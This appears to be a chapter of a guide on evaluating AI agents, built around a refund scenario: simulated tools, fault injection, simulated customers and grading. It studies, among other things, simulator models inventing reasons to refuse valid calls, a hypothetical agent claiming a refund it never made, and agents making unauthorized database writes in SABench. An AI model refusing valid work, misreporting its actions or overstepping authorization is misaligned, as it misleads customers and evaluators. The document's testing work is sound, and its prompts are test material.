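Zhang and colleagues measured the two kinds of validation separately. The coded rules caught every syntactic error, such as a missing argument. The model caught only 63% to 71% of semantic errors, depending on which model they used. A semantic error is a correctly formed call with the wrong meaning, as when an agent passes "Apple Inc." to a tool that expects the stock symbol AAPL. A simulated tool that misses such errors accepts calls that the real one would reject, so tests that use it will overstate how well the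 agent performs.

They also checked how much the simulation affected the final verdict. A model judged whether GPT-4o's solutions to a set of tasks had succeeded, once from runs with real tools and once from runs with simulated ones. It correctly identified 96.7% of the successful solutions with real tools and 91.3% with simulated ones, and 87.5% of the failed solutions in both cases. The drop is modest, but this is only indirect evidence that the simulated responses were accurate, because a judge can often reach the right verdict on a successful task even when some of the simulated data are wrong.

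### How closely simulations match the real thing

Few studies compare simulated tools directly with real ones. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of simulated environments, lists fidelity among the aspects that researchers have not studied enough. *MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) makes one of the few direct comparisons, using simulated personal and workplace applications.

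People wrote valid calls for each tool, and a language model altered these to produce invalid ones with wrong types, missing fields, out-of-range values or contradictory arguments. The researchers sent both the valid and invalid calls to the real services through test accounts and collected the responses. A language model then wrote a Python program for each tool that reproduced the observed behaviour and kept its data in a shared file. During tests, this program answered the calls without using a language model.

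To check the result, Wang and colleagues took 50 recorded traces that used the 14 tools of Lark, a workplace messaging and calendar service. Half had succeeded with the real tools and half had failed. A simulation can fail just because its data lack a user who existed in the real account, so the researchers worked out each trace's starting state and loaded it first. For comparison, they tested a simulation based only on the tools' documentation.

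| | Code built from real calls | Documentation only |
|---|---|---|
| Successful traces that also succeeded in the simulation | 23 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
| Failed traces that also failed in the simulation | 24 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Overall agreement | 94% | 58% |

Half the traces were successful and half failed, so guessing would agree 50% of the time, and the simulator did hardly better with documentation alone. It rejected more than half of the valid requests, often because it applied restrictions that Lark doesn't have. Documentation usually describes what a tool does when all goes well and leaves out many of its rules and error messages. The live calls supplied these.

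The 94% is encouraging, but it comes from one service and only 50 traces, so the margin is roughly 84% to 98%. It also measures only whether the simulated call succeeded or failed as the real one did, and a simulated call can succeed but still store the wrong data. Errors also accumulate over calls, as they do over an agent's steps. At 94% per call, with independent errors, all five calls in Ruth's reference solution would get the right response in only 73% of runs.

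*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) examined the stored data directly. It gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the complete current state of an environment, a tool call and the tool's code. Each model had to write the tool's response and list every change to the state. A program applied those changes and compared the result with what the real code had produced. The benchmark has 400 such cases from 167 environments.

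The models predicted the state correctly in 99% to 100% of cases when nothing changed, but in only 10% to 23% when something did, or 19% to 25% with reasoning turned on. Accuracy generally fell as the number of changes grew. In a larger set with 100 cases at each level, the models predicted a single change correctly in 53% to 81% of cases, two changes in 22% to 39%, and five changes in 1% to 6%. The decline was not perfectly steady because some calls make many identical changes, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar, which are easier to predict.

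Some models invented reasons to reject valid calls. In one case, the call added three wildlife observations made more than 11 days apart. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates within a minute of each other, and three other models rejected valid latitudes such as 38.75. In another case, DeepSeek-V3.2 refused to complete a task because it was "already completed", although the state showed it as in progress. Errors that don't show in the response are more dangerous for a tester. For four of the seven models, 50% to 64% of the wrong predictions with three or more changes still had exactly the right response. The agent would have read a correct confirmation while the data behind it were wrong, and a grader that checks the end state would have counted the error against the agent.

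A prediction counts as wrong if a single timestamp differs, even though no model can guess what the clock will read. Unguessable values like this occur in 23% to 28% of the failures with three or more changes, so they can't explain most of them. GPT-5.4 got 48 of the 250 cases with three or more changes right (19%), and counting every failure that involved such a value as a success would raise that only to about 42%. Newer models may do better than these. But Liu and colleagues gave them the tool's code, which a simulator working from documentation doesn't have.

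These figures aren't directly comparable with the 94% that Castellani and colleagues report, because one study compared responses and the other required an exact match of the whole state after the call. A model can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. The second matters more for a test that grades the end state, as Ruth's scenario does. It makes sense to have a language model write the simulated tool as code, which people can read and test, and have that code answer the calls. Responses that a model invents during the run are better suited to tools that only look things up, or to a quick search for risky behaviour whose findings someone will confirm later.

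### Deliberate faults

Real tools time out, reject requests and return old data, so a simulated tool that always works is unrealistic. Testers can make a simulated tool fail on purpose, which is called fault injection. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) defines a fault by its probability, its effect on the response, and whether a retry can succeed. The last property determines what a good agent should do.

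| Fault | Example for the refund agent | Can a retry succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | `get_order` does not respond within 30 seconds | Yes |
| Temporary rate limit | The shop's system refuses further requests for a minute | Yes, after a wait |
| Permanent rate limit | The shop's system has suspended the agent's account | No |
| Incomplete response | The order arrives without its delivery date | Yes |
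| Changed format | The price appears as 6400 cents instead of $64 | No, the agent has to interpret it |
| Stale data | `get_order` shows the order as it was yesterday | No, the agent needs another source |
| Misleading error | `issue_refund` returns "order not found" when the payment system is down | Only once the payment system is back |

The misleading error tests whether an agent compares a message with what it already knows. The agent has just read order 1041, so it should know that the order exists and not tell Ruth that the shop has no record of her lamp.

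A small program between the agent and its tools is enough to produce all of these. Testers have to decide whether each fault should be random or occur at a chosen step. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) draws its faults at random, with a probability of up to 0.5 at each step that uses a tool, so longer tasks tend to have more faults. At a probability of 0.2, a run with Ruth's five calls has a 67% chance of at least one fault (1 − 0.8⁵). A fixed random seed lets testers repeat a run with the same faults and compare two recovery methods under matched conditions. In AgentCheck, the developer tests a fix by turning it on, running the agent again with the identical fault and checking whether the failure disappears.

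A permanent fault can make a scenario impossible to pass. If `issue_refund` never works, no agent can refund the lamp, so the condition for success has to change. For Ruth's scenario, a reasonable new condition would be that the agent escalates the lamp refund and doesn't tell her the money is on its way.

### A refund paid twice

A timeout tells the agent that no response arrived. It doesn't tell the agent whether the tool did its work. The request may have got lost on the way to the payment system, or the system may have paid and its confirmation got lost on the way back. The simulation can produce both:

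```
function refund_with_timeout(order_id, amount, when):
    if when == "before payment":
        return error("request timed out")
    issue_refund(order_id, amount)       # the money moves
    return error("request timed out")    # the agent never learns it
```

The harness uses this function for the agent's first attempt to refund the lamp and the normal tool for later attempts. The agent receives the same message in both versions, and the result depends on its next step.

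| What the agent does next | Timeout before payment | Timeout after payment |
|---|---|---|
| Calls `issue_refund` again at once | One refund of $64 | Two refunds, $128 in total |
| Tells Ruth that the refund failed | No refund | One refund of $64, but Ruth has been misinformed |
| Calls `get_order`, and pays only if it shows no refund | One refund of $64 | One refund of $64 |

Only the last agent is right in both versions. The two versions form a pair, like the scenarios with the two kettles, and an agent should have to pass both. In the second row, the late timeout leaves the database correct, so only the trace shows that the agent misinformed Ruth.

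Some scaffolds automatically retry a failed call, so the double payment can happen before the model has seen any error, and a better prompt would not prevent it. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the caller attaches to each intended payment. If a second request arrives with a label the system has already processed, the system returns the first result without paying again. If the shop's real tool accepts such a key, the simulated one should too, or the test will show a risk that the shop and its customers don't face.

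### How much faults hurt agents

Visible, temporary tool faults do little damage to most current agents. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks. They injected faults with a probability of 0.2, most often timeouts and server errors. They measured robustness as the success rate with faults divided by the success rate without them, capped at 1, so an agent that drops from 80% to 76% scores 0.95. Most models scored close to 1. Rephrasing the user's instructions did more harm than the tool faults, a result they call counterintuitive.

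In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo and Owotogbe (2026) got a very different result. They ran two open-weight OpenAI models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, in three scaffolds. Under faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model did not keep a larger share of its score than the smaller one.

The main difference between the studies is probably the type of fault. Rabanser and colleagues tested recovery from temporary errors, where a second attempt often works. Most of the faults that Iannillo and Owotogbe injected were permanent, and an agent that permanently loses a tool may be unable to finish its task. Part of the 60% drop therefore reflects how much the tasks depended on the broken tools, and would remain even if the agents handled every error perfectly. The studies also used different models, so neither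 shows how today's strongest models cope with permanent faults.

Agents seem to have more trouble with faults that aren't obvious. Mazumder and Lia tested five agents on 120 scenarios with 12 types of fault, including out-of-date values and tampered tool descriptions. The best agent passed 105 scenarios and the weakest 77. The agents seldom crashed, and usually accepted a wrong output and carried on confidently. This fits the results of Rabanser and colleagues, since an error message prompts an agent to try again, while a plausible but outdated delivery date does not. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators* tests such outputs separately because they raise no ordinary error that a program could catch. For the refund agent, a test with a stale `get_order` result is likely to reveal more than another test with a timeout.

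### Checking a simulated tool against the real one

Before the shop trusts any result from its simulation, it should compare the simulated tools with the real ones. It can use the payment provider's test mode so that no money moves. The procedure below combines the methods of Wang et al. and Castellani et al. with a few additions.

1. **Collect calls.** For `issue_refund`, these include a normal refund, a missing amount, an amount in words, an amount of zero, an order that doesn't exist, and a second refund for the same order. Calls from traces of real agents belong in the set too, because agents format arguments in ways that programmers don't foresee.
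2. **Record the real tool.** For each call, save the data before it, the response, and the data after it.
3. **Repeat the calls in the simulation.** Load the saved starting data and set the clock to the same time first. Otherwise a missing order or a different date will look like a fault in the tool.
4. **Compare three things separately:** whether the call succeeded, what the response contained, and what changed in the data. Refund numbers and timestamps may differ as long as they have the right form.
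5. **Test sequences.** Refund the lamp and look up the order, then refund it again and look it up again. Single calls from a fresh start can't reveal a simulation that forgets.
6. **Sort the mismatches by their effect on the agent.** A differently worded error may not matter, but a valid call that the simulation rejects will fail good agents, and an invalid call that it accepts will pass bad ones.
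7. **Run some agents on both versions.** If the same agent passes noticeably more often on one of them, the comparison of calls has missed something.

Suppose the shop compares the real and simulated tools' responses to 60 calls, and 57 match. In one mismatch, the wording of an error differs. In another, an agent wrote the order number as "#1041". The real tool ignores the "#", but the simulated one returns "order not found", so an agent that works in the shop would have failed the test.

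The third mismatch affects the timeout test. For the first minute after a payment, the real `get_order` shows the refund as "pending", while the simulated one immediately shows it as "refunded". An agent that looks only for the word "refunded" would pass the test but pay Ruth twice in the real shop. The simulated tool has to return "pending" for the first minute too.

After the repairs, the shop should test the simulation on new calls, since it adjusted the simulation to fit the old ones. If 60 new calls all match, the true rate of mismatches for calls of that kind is probably below 5%. (With no mismatches in n independent calls, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3/n.) Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 matching calls, which a script can make in minutes. The shop can run the same script whenever the payment provider releases a new version, and update the simulation if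 a response has changed.

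## Simulating the user

The refund agent also needs a customer to talk to. Hiring people to play Ruth Petersen in every run would be slow and expensive, and each person would play her differently. Most testers therefore have a second language model, called the simulated user, play the customer. The simulated user determines what the agent learns about the customer's problem and when, so a faulty one can distort a test as much as a faulty tool can.

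### How a simulated user works

The harness sends the model private instructions and the conversation so far, and the model writes the customer's next message. The agent makes whatever tool calls it needs and replies. The harness passes the reply back to the simulated user but leaves out the tool calls and their results, because a customer wouldn't see them. Otherwise Ruth could learn from the `get_order` result that the kettle arrived 45 days ago.

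The instructions contain the customer's goal, the facts she may disclose, her manner, and a rule for when to stop. *STT-Arena* (2026), a tool-use benchmark, has a few lines of general rules that require the simulated user to stay consistent with its profile, invent nothing, reveal withheld details only when the agent asks for them, and send a fixed signal when the task is complete. The harness ends the run when it receives the signal, but it also needs a turn limit in case the signal never comes.

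Simulated users with their own tools, like those in τ²-bench's telecom tasks, are easier to control because they can check a mock phone instead of making up an answer. In 2025, Sierra measured an error rate of 16% for these users and a critical error rate of 6%. In the retail tasks, where the simulated user has only written instructions, the rates were 40% and 12%.

### Ruth's instructions

Ruth has to press for a refund that the policy forbids, without giving away that the policy forbids it. These instructions do that:

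```
You are Ruth Petersen, writing to an online shop's support chat.

The simulated user wants their money back for a lamp that arrived with a cracked shade and for a kettle they no longer want.

FACTS
- Your email address is ruth.petersen@example.com.
- The lamp cost $64 and the kettle cost $28.
- You don't know the order numbers, the exact delivery dates
  or the shop's refund rules. If asked, say so.

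MANNER
- Write short, plain messages. Bring up the lamp first.
- Give other facts only when the agent asks for them.
- Don't mention the kettle until the agent has refunded the lamp,
  refused to, or passed the request to someone else.
- If the agent refuses a refund, ask once for an exception.
  Then accept the answer.
- If the agent offers something else, say you'd rather have the money.

STOPPING
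- When the agent has given a final answer on both items and isn't
  waiting for you, write FINISHED and nothing else.
```

A careless author might write that Ruth wants a refund for a kettle "that is past the 30-day limit". The simulated Ruth could then mention the limit herself, which would remind the agent of the rule it should apply. She might also give in at once, because her instructions imply that the agent is right to refuse. For the same reason, the line about exceptions applies to any refusal rather than singling out the kettle.

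The paired scenarios make it easy to check whether the customer's instructions leak the answer. In one scenario, the kettle arrived 26 days ago and the agent should refund it. Ruth's instructions can be the same in both, because nothing in them depends on the date. If the scenario's author has to change what the customer knows to get the other result, the instructions probably contain part of the answer.

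A simulated user can also end the conversation too early. Suppose the agent asks Ruth to confirm a $64 refund, and she agrees and ends the conversation in the same message. The run stops before the agent can issue the refund, so the agent fails the test because of the simulator's mistake. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by using a second model to check every attempt to end the conversation and block it if the agent still has something to do or is waiting for confirmation.

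### When the simulated user breaks its instructions

Simulated users don't always follow their instructions, even when the instructions are good. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family and had seven models take turns playing the customer. For each task, another model wrote several checks based on the customer's private instructions and then graded the customer on them. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, depending only on which model played the customer. In 24.4% of the successful runs, the customer had broken at least one instruction.

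The most common fault was giving information too early. For example, one simulated customer opened a telecom conversation with a name and phone number that the agent hadn't asked for. Giving information early changed the agent's success rate by only about 4 points on average, but agents that succeeded with such customers made about one fewer tool call, so they passed an easier test. Customers who strayed from their goal, for example by stopping early or accepting a result their instructions ruled out, were rarer but lowered the success rate by about 52 points.

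These figures depend on the judgement of one model, which both wrote the checks and applied them. For the telecom tasks, Jain and Sandhu also compared the customer's tool calls with the required ones. The customer had skipped a required action in 54 runs, and had passed every check in 23 of them.

Early disclosure would do more damage in Ruth's scenario, because the agent's known fault appears only after it has granted a refund. If Ruth asks about both items in her first message, the agent may look up both orders before it refunds anything and handle the kettle correctly. The run would then pass without the fault being tested.

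Some benchmarks are less sensitive to the choice of user model. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), the score of a GPT-5.5 agent varied little between user models, with a standard deviation of about 2 points, and a manual review found only 4 wrong replies out of 312. *BizAgentBench* (2026) also reports a small spread. Its simulated customers broke the interaction rules on 4 of 50 tasks, for example by approving several actions at once. A prompt that spelled out the order of their actions eliminated these violations. Testers can't tell beforehand how sensitive a new set of scenarios will be, but they can easily try a second user model.

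### Comparing simulated users with people

A simulated user can follow every instruction and still behave unlike a real customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) studied this using τ-bench's retail tasks, always with GPT-4o as the agent. The study first ran all 115 tasks three times with each of four models playing the customer. The agent passed 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

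They then replaced the simulated customer with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, who each completed four tasks. They selected 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. A task's level was the number of successes, from zero to five, in five earlier runs where GPT-4o played both agent and customer.

On the same 18 tasks, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with US participants and 50.0% with simulated customers, a difference of about 5 points. The 50.0% follows from choosing equal numbers of tasks with simulated success rates of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. These tasks are harder on average than the full set, so the 45.2% is not comparable with the 67% to 76% on the full set.

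Larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in that average. To measure them, Seshadri and colleagues adapted a statistic called expected calibration error. If the success rate at difficulty level i is hᵢ with people and sᵢ with simulated users, and level i accounts for a share wᵢ of the human conversations, the error is Σ wᵢ|hᵢ − sᵢ|. For US participants it was 15.1 points. On the hardest tasks, which the agent never passed with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time.

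Part of the gap on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the tasks were sorted. The same five runs set the difficulty levels and supplied the simulated success rates, and a task can fail all five by bad luck. If all true success rates were equally common, tasks with no success in five runs would have an average true rate of 1/7, or about 14%. The same calculation gives 57% for tasks with three successes, so the sorting explains little of the drop from 60% to 39%.

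The results also varied with how people spoke. The US participants were white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, all | 45.2% | 15.1 |
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, AAVE | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
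| US, AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The 11-point difference between the two US groups remained significant after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people over 55, the difference was 19 points, though only 22 AAVE speakers of that age took part. The differences between countries were not significant. A shop that tests only with simulated customers could miss that its agent serves some real customers much worse than others.

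*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, March 2026) reports a broader comparison, in which 451 people in the United States and 31 models played the customer in all 165 of τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose models, up to 77.8%.

The simulated customers were too cooperative. They volunteered details, tolerated the agent's mistakes and rarely showed frustration. About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o used polite phrases about three times as often. In a task about returning an air purifier, a person playing the customer answered the agent's questions in fragments, was unsure which order it was and needed eight turns, while GPT-4o wrote full sentences and finished in three.

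Better models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically, and prompting for more realistic behavior didn't help overall either. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back after errors, its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did.

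A simulation can make tasks too easy on average and still understate success on the hardest ones. Simulated users raised the average success rate in both studies, and an average can be too high while the figure for a few hard tasks is too low. Besides the effect of sorting, the variety among real users may explain the low figure for hard tasks. One user model tends to approach a task in much the same way every time, so if its approach confuses the agent, the agent keeps failing. Dozens of people will phrase the request differently, and some of them will succeed. Neither study tested this explanation.

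The human results are also imperfect, because participants were playing a role and some misunderstood their instructions or skipped part of the task. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the customer for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulated users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues used a model to filter out conversations in which the participant played the role badly, which makes their baseline less vulnerable to this problem. They also compared separate groups of people and found a calibration error of 8.1 points. GPT-4o's was 9.6, so much of a measured calibration error can be ordinary variation between people.

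### Customers who leave and customers who argue

A person playing a customer keeps going because the task requires it, but real customers can lose interest. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compares simulated customers with real ones, including some who lost interest. It uses 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen gave a simulated customer the real conversation up to a certain point, asked for the next message and compared it with the real customer's. Another model rated both messages from 0 to 4 by how close the customer seemed to buying.

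The simulation was nearly accurate for people who eventually bought, with an average error of +0.09, but the error rose to +0.40 for those who didn't. Non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their real messages but only 13.5% of the simulated ones. For example, where a real customer wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked about the price.

Telling the simulated customer that it could be uninterested or impatient reduced the error for non-buyers to +0.10 but made buyers too reluctant, at −0.19. The model became more resistant overall but no better at identifying who would leave. The evidence comes from one service in one culture, and a model assigned the labels, although the result was similar when Chen used a different model as either the customer or the labeler.

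The simulated Ruth has the same patience and will answer ten needless questions before she gets her $64, while a real customer might give up after three. The shop can write a version in which she leaves if the agent asks for the same information twice. That version will penalize an agent that wastes customers' time, but it won't predict how many real customers leave.

Ruth also has to argue when the agent refuses her, but some models push back just as often when the agent agrees with them. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used real chatbot conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. A simulated user based on GPT-6 Luna pushed back after 27.1% of each.

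Luna reacted mostly to whether the assistant was right. After challenges that a judging model considered correct, Luna pushed back 21% of the time, compared with 49% after incorrect ones. For real users the figures were 19% and 24%. Luna sometimes pushed back even when the assistant endorsed the claim Luna was supposed to believe. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, by contrast, responded to being challenged much as people did, but pushed back about twice as often after a challenge.

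These were general chatbot conversations, and customers who want money may behave differently. But if the pattern carries over, a simulated Ruth would press hardest when the agent wrongly refuses the lamp and give up easily when it rightly refuses the kettle. The scenario needs her to press about the kettle, because it tests whether the agent holds to a correct refusal under pressure. Her instructions therefore include asking for an exception, and the tester should confirm in the trace that she did.

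### Uncooperative users

Testers can deliberately add difficult behaviour to a simulated user rather than rely on the model to be difficult in a realistic way. Shim and colleagues started with a cooperative simulated user and added four kinds of uncooperative behaviour.

| Behaviour | How the simulator produces it | What Ruth might do |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible requests | A model adds requests to the goal that the agent's tools can't fulfil | Ask for a courier to collect the lamp today |
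| Tangents | A model adds off-topic remarks, and complaints if the agent ignores them | Ask which lamp would suit her living room |
| Impatience | Each failure or delay makes an angry message more likely, and the anger lasts | Threaten to leave a bad review |
| Incomplete messages | A model shortens a message, or the program cuts it off partway | Write "lamp broken refund" |

An uncooperative customer who never provides her email address would make the task impossible. To prevent this, the simulator divides the goal into pieces of information and tracks which ones the customer has conveyed. If she tries to leave too soon, it makes her supply the rest. The harness repeats the conversation if a final check finds anything still missing. The remaining failures are therefore more likely to come from the agent's trouble with the customer's behaviour than from a lack of information.

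Simulated users who went off on tangents lowered success rates the most, by an average of 29% relative to cooperative users across five models and two benchmarks. On τ-bench, GPT-4.1-mini passed 45.5% of runs with cooperative customers, 39.5% when customers went off on tangents and 33.8% when they were also impatient. Impatience alone barely affected GPT-4.1-mini, but some other agents spent so many messages apologizing that they risked running out of steps. All five models are now old, and current ones may cope better.

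The simulated customers were easier for agents to handle when Shim and colleagues only described the behaviours in the prompt, without the full simulator. On a set of booking tasks with tangents and incomplete messages, GPT-4.1-mini passed 87.6% of runs with the prompt alone and 76.1% with the full simulator.

### Choosing and checking a simulated user

The shop should run its scenarios with at least two or three user models, preferably from different companies, and use the same ones for every agent it compares. Suppose the refund agent passes 70% of runs with one model as Ruth, 72% with another and 90% with a third. If the traces show that the third model mentions the kettle in its opening message, the 90% is weak evidence of how well the agent works.

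The shop also needs an automatic check for such departures. A few lines of code can test whether the word "kettle" appears before the agent has dealt with the lamp. A model can judge the rest, such as whether Ruth invented a delivery date. The judging prompt in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) instructs the model to judge the customer against the customer's hidden instructions, ignore how well the agent performed, and not fault the customer when the framework ended the conversation. *EgoBench* (2026) also checks whether the customer sticks to the original goal when the agent recommends something else.

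Testers should check whether the simulated user followed its instructions in successful runs as well as failed ones. Suppose the agent passes 35 of 50 runs, and Ruth, the simulated user, broke her instructions in 10 of the passes and 5 of the failures. Checking only the failures and discarding those 5 gives a success rate of 78% (35 of 45), while discarding all 15 faulty runs gives 71% (25 of 35). Repeating the faulty runs with a corrected Ruth is better than discarding them, since she may have gone wrong mostly in the harder conversations, and discarding those would leave an easier set of tests.

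Checks on simulated users can miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users, such as stopping early, approving broken work and favouring one agent. They then applied four published evaluation methods. The best detected six faults and the worst none. All four missed the favouritism, although it changed the agents' ranking. Their own new method detected all ten. It compares the resulting ranking of agents with a reference, the simulated users' overall behaviour with that of real users, and each conversation with the person it represents. They designed it with these gaps in mind, so it may do less well on other faults. The shop can test its own check in the same way, by telling Ruth to ask for both refunds at once and seeing whether the check detects it.

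The shop needs some conversations with people to support any claim about real customers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones from every domain. The repeat tests are mainly for checking whether the agent that does better in simulation also does better with people. The shop's support staff would be poor stand-ins for customers because they know the 30-day rule. Participants should also resemble the shop's customers in age and in how they speak and write.

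A scripted user with fixed messages is better when exact repetition matters more than realism, for instance when a developer wants to know whether a change has fixed the kettle error. Ruth's script could open with the lamp and her email address, answer any request for confirmation with "Yes, please", ask about the kettle once the database shows a refund for the lamp, and then ask for an exception. A script works badly when the agent asks a question the script's author didn't foresee, so some testers may prefer to have a model choose each message from a fixed list. Ruth's wording then stays the same in every run, though the order of her messages can still vary.

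## Deciding whether a run succeeded

In Ruth Petersen's scenario, a run succeeds if exactly one refund exists at the end, for $64 on the lamp order, and the kettle order is unchanged. A grader turns this condition into a check that a program or a model can carry out. Checks can cover the agent's messages, its tool calls or the final database, and a failed run can pass a check that covers only one of these.

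### Four runs of the refund scenario

- **Run A** follows the reference solution. The agent identifies Ruth, reads the policy, looks up the lamp, refunds $64, looks up the kettle and declines to refund it.
- **Run B** reaches the same end state by another path. The agent looks up both orders as soon as it has identified Ruth and only then reads the policy.
- **Run C** contains the same lookups as run A, but the agent never calls `issue_refund`. It tells Ruth that it has refunded her $64, and it declines the kettle.
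- **Run D** matches run A until Ruth asks about the kettle. The agent then refunds the $28 as well.

Runs A and B should pass, and runs C and D should fail.

| What the grader checks | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A message confirms a $64 refund | passes | passes | wrongly passes | wrongly passes |
| The calls match the reference solution exactly | passes | wrongly fails | fails | fails |
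| The expected calls occur in order, with extra calls allowed | passes | wrongly fails | fails | wrongly passes |
| The database contains a $64 refund for order 1041 | passes | passes | fails | wrongly passes |
| The whole database matches the expected one | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| Required events occur and forbidden ones don't | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| A model judges the whole trace against a rubric | passes | passes | fails, if the model notices the missing call | fails, if the model applies the 30-day rule |

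### Messages and tool calls

The simplest grader searches the agent's messages for a word or a number. It passes run C because it checks only what the agent claims. A search for "64" would even pass an agent that wrote "I can't refund the $64". Text checks make sense when the customer has asked for information. In one of τ-bench's retail tasks, the customer wants to know how much two options would save, so Sierra requires "54.04" and "41.64" to appear in the agent's replies and also checks the database.

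A convincing reply is weak evidence that a run succeeded. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 systems on 555 simulated business tasks, such as payments, returns and appointments. In 402 of the tasks, a model judged the agent's replies while programs checked its tool calls and the database. The replies passed in 5,592 runs, but 650 of those runs (12%) failed another check, usually because the agent had left out a required action.

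Matching the tool calls against the reference solution correctly fails run C, where `issue_refund` is missing, but it also fails run B, whose agent did nothing wrong. A looser version allows extra calls as long as the expected ones occur in order. It still fails run B, and it passes run D, whose trace contains every expected call plus a forbidden one.

### Comparing the end state

A required-record check looks in the database for a $64 refund on order 1041. It gets runs A, B and C right, whatever path the agent took and whatever it told Ruth. It passes run D because the query doesn't cover the kettle.

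Comparing the whole end state, as τ-bench does, closes this gap. Run D fails this test because its refunds table has a second row.

Comparing the final database with the reference solution's only works if a scenario has a single correct end state, and Ruth's has two. When she asks for an exception, the agent may decline again or escalate her request, and escalating adds a record to the staff's queue. The comparison would fail an agent that escalated, even though the rules allow it. One remedy is to rewrite the scenario until only one outcome is correct. Sierra did this with its retail tasks, running each more than 40 times and examining the ones the agent rarely passed.

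The other remedy is to state which differences are acceptable. AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark set in a simulated world of apps and people, does this with small test programs that compare the data before and after a run. As Banerjee and colleagues describe them, these programs distinguish required changes from allowed ones, and the agent may take any path. Any other change counts as damage. For Ruth's scenario, the list would be short:

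| Change during the run | Status |
|---|---|
| A $64 refund on order 1041 | Required |
| An escalation of order 1018 | Allowed |
| Anything else | Unwanted |

Listing the acceptable changes is safer than listing the unacceptable ones, because nobody can foresee everything an agent might break. CRM-Agent-Bench checks only the records that a task's author has named. Banerjee and colleagues tested this limit by taking a valid checkout and adding an unrequested $1 transfer between two accounts. The run still passed, because the task didn't mention those balances.

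### Side effects

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a study from October 2026, applies the same idea to an agent's individual actions. Its benchmark, SABench, has 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task lists the changes, or writes, that the user has authorized. The grader extracts every successful write from the trace and replays them on the starting data to see whether the agent reached the goal. It then removes the permitted writes:

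unauthorized writes = W \ (A ∪ B)

Here W is the set of writes the agent made, A is the set the user authorized, and B is the set of bookkeeping writes, such as marking an email as read after answering it. In run D, W contains two refunds and A contains one, which leaves the refund for the kettle. In run C, W is empty, so the run fails only on its goal. Because W is a set, identical writes count once. If an agent refunded the lamp twice, the subtraction would leave nothing, so the goal has to require exactly one refund.

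In one task, the user asks the agent to answer a client's complaint about a technical fault. Four of the 11 models also added a comment to a related internal ticket. A grader that checked only for the reply would have passed all four.

Across 2,211 runs, 15.2% contained an unauthorized write. Among runs that reached their goal, the figure was 12.8%, but this is inflated by 45 tasks that have no goal conditions, so every run of them counts as having reached its goal. In these tasks the request is ambiguous, and the agent should ask a question before changing anything. They account for 192 of the 252 successful runs with an unauthorized write. In the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs contained one.

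Models with similar success rates differed widely in how often they made unauthorized writes. DeepSeek V3.2 reached the goal in 87.6% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 88.1%, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorized writes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Each model attempted each task only once, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

People don't always agree on what a user has authorized. Three annotators judged 106 writes without seeing the grader's verdicts, and they reached no clear majority on 28. On the other 78, the majority agreed with the grader 72 times. A looser standard that counts only writes visible to outsiders, such as emails to customers, lowers the overall rate from 15.2% to 7.6%. The shop therefore has to decide whether an unrequested note on Ruth's order is a fault or good service.

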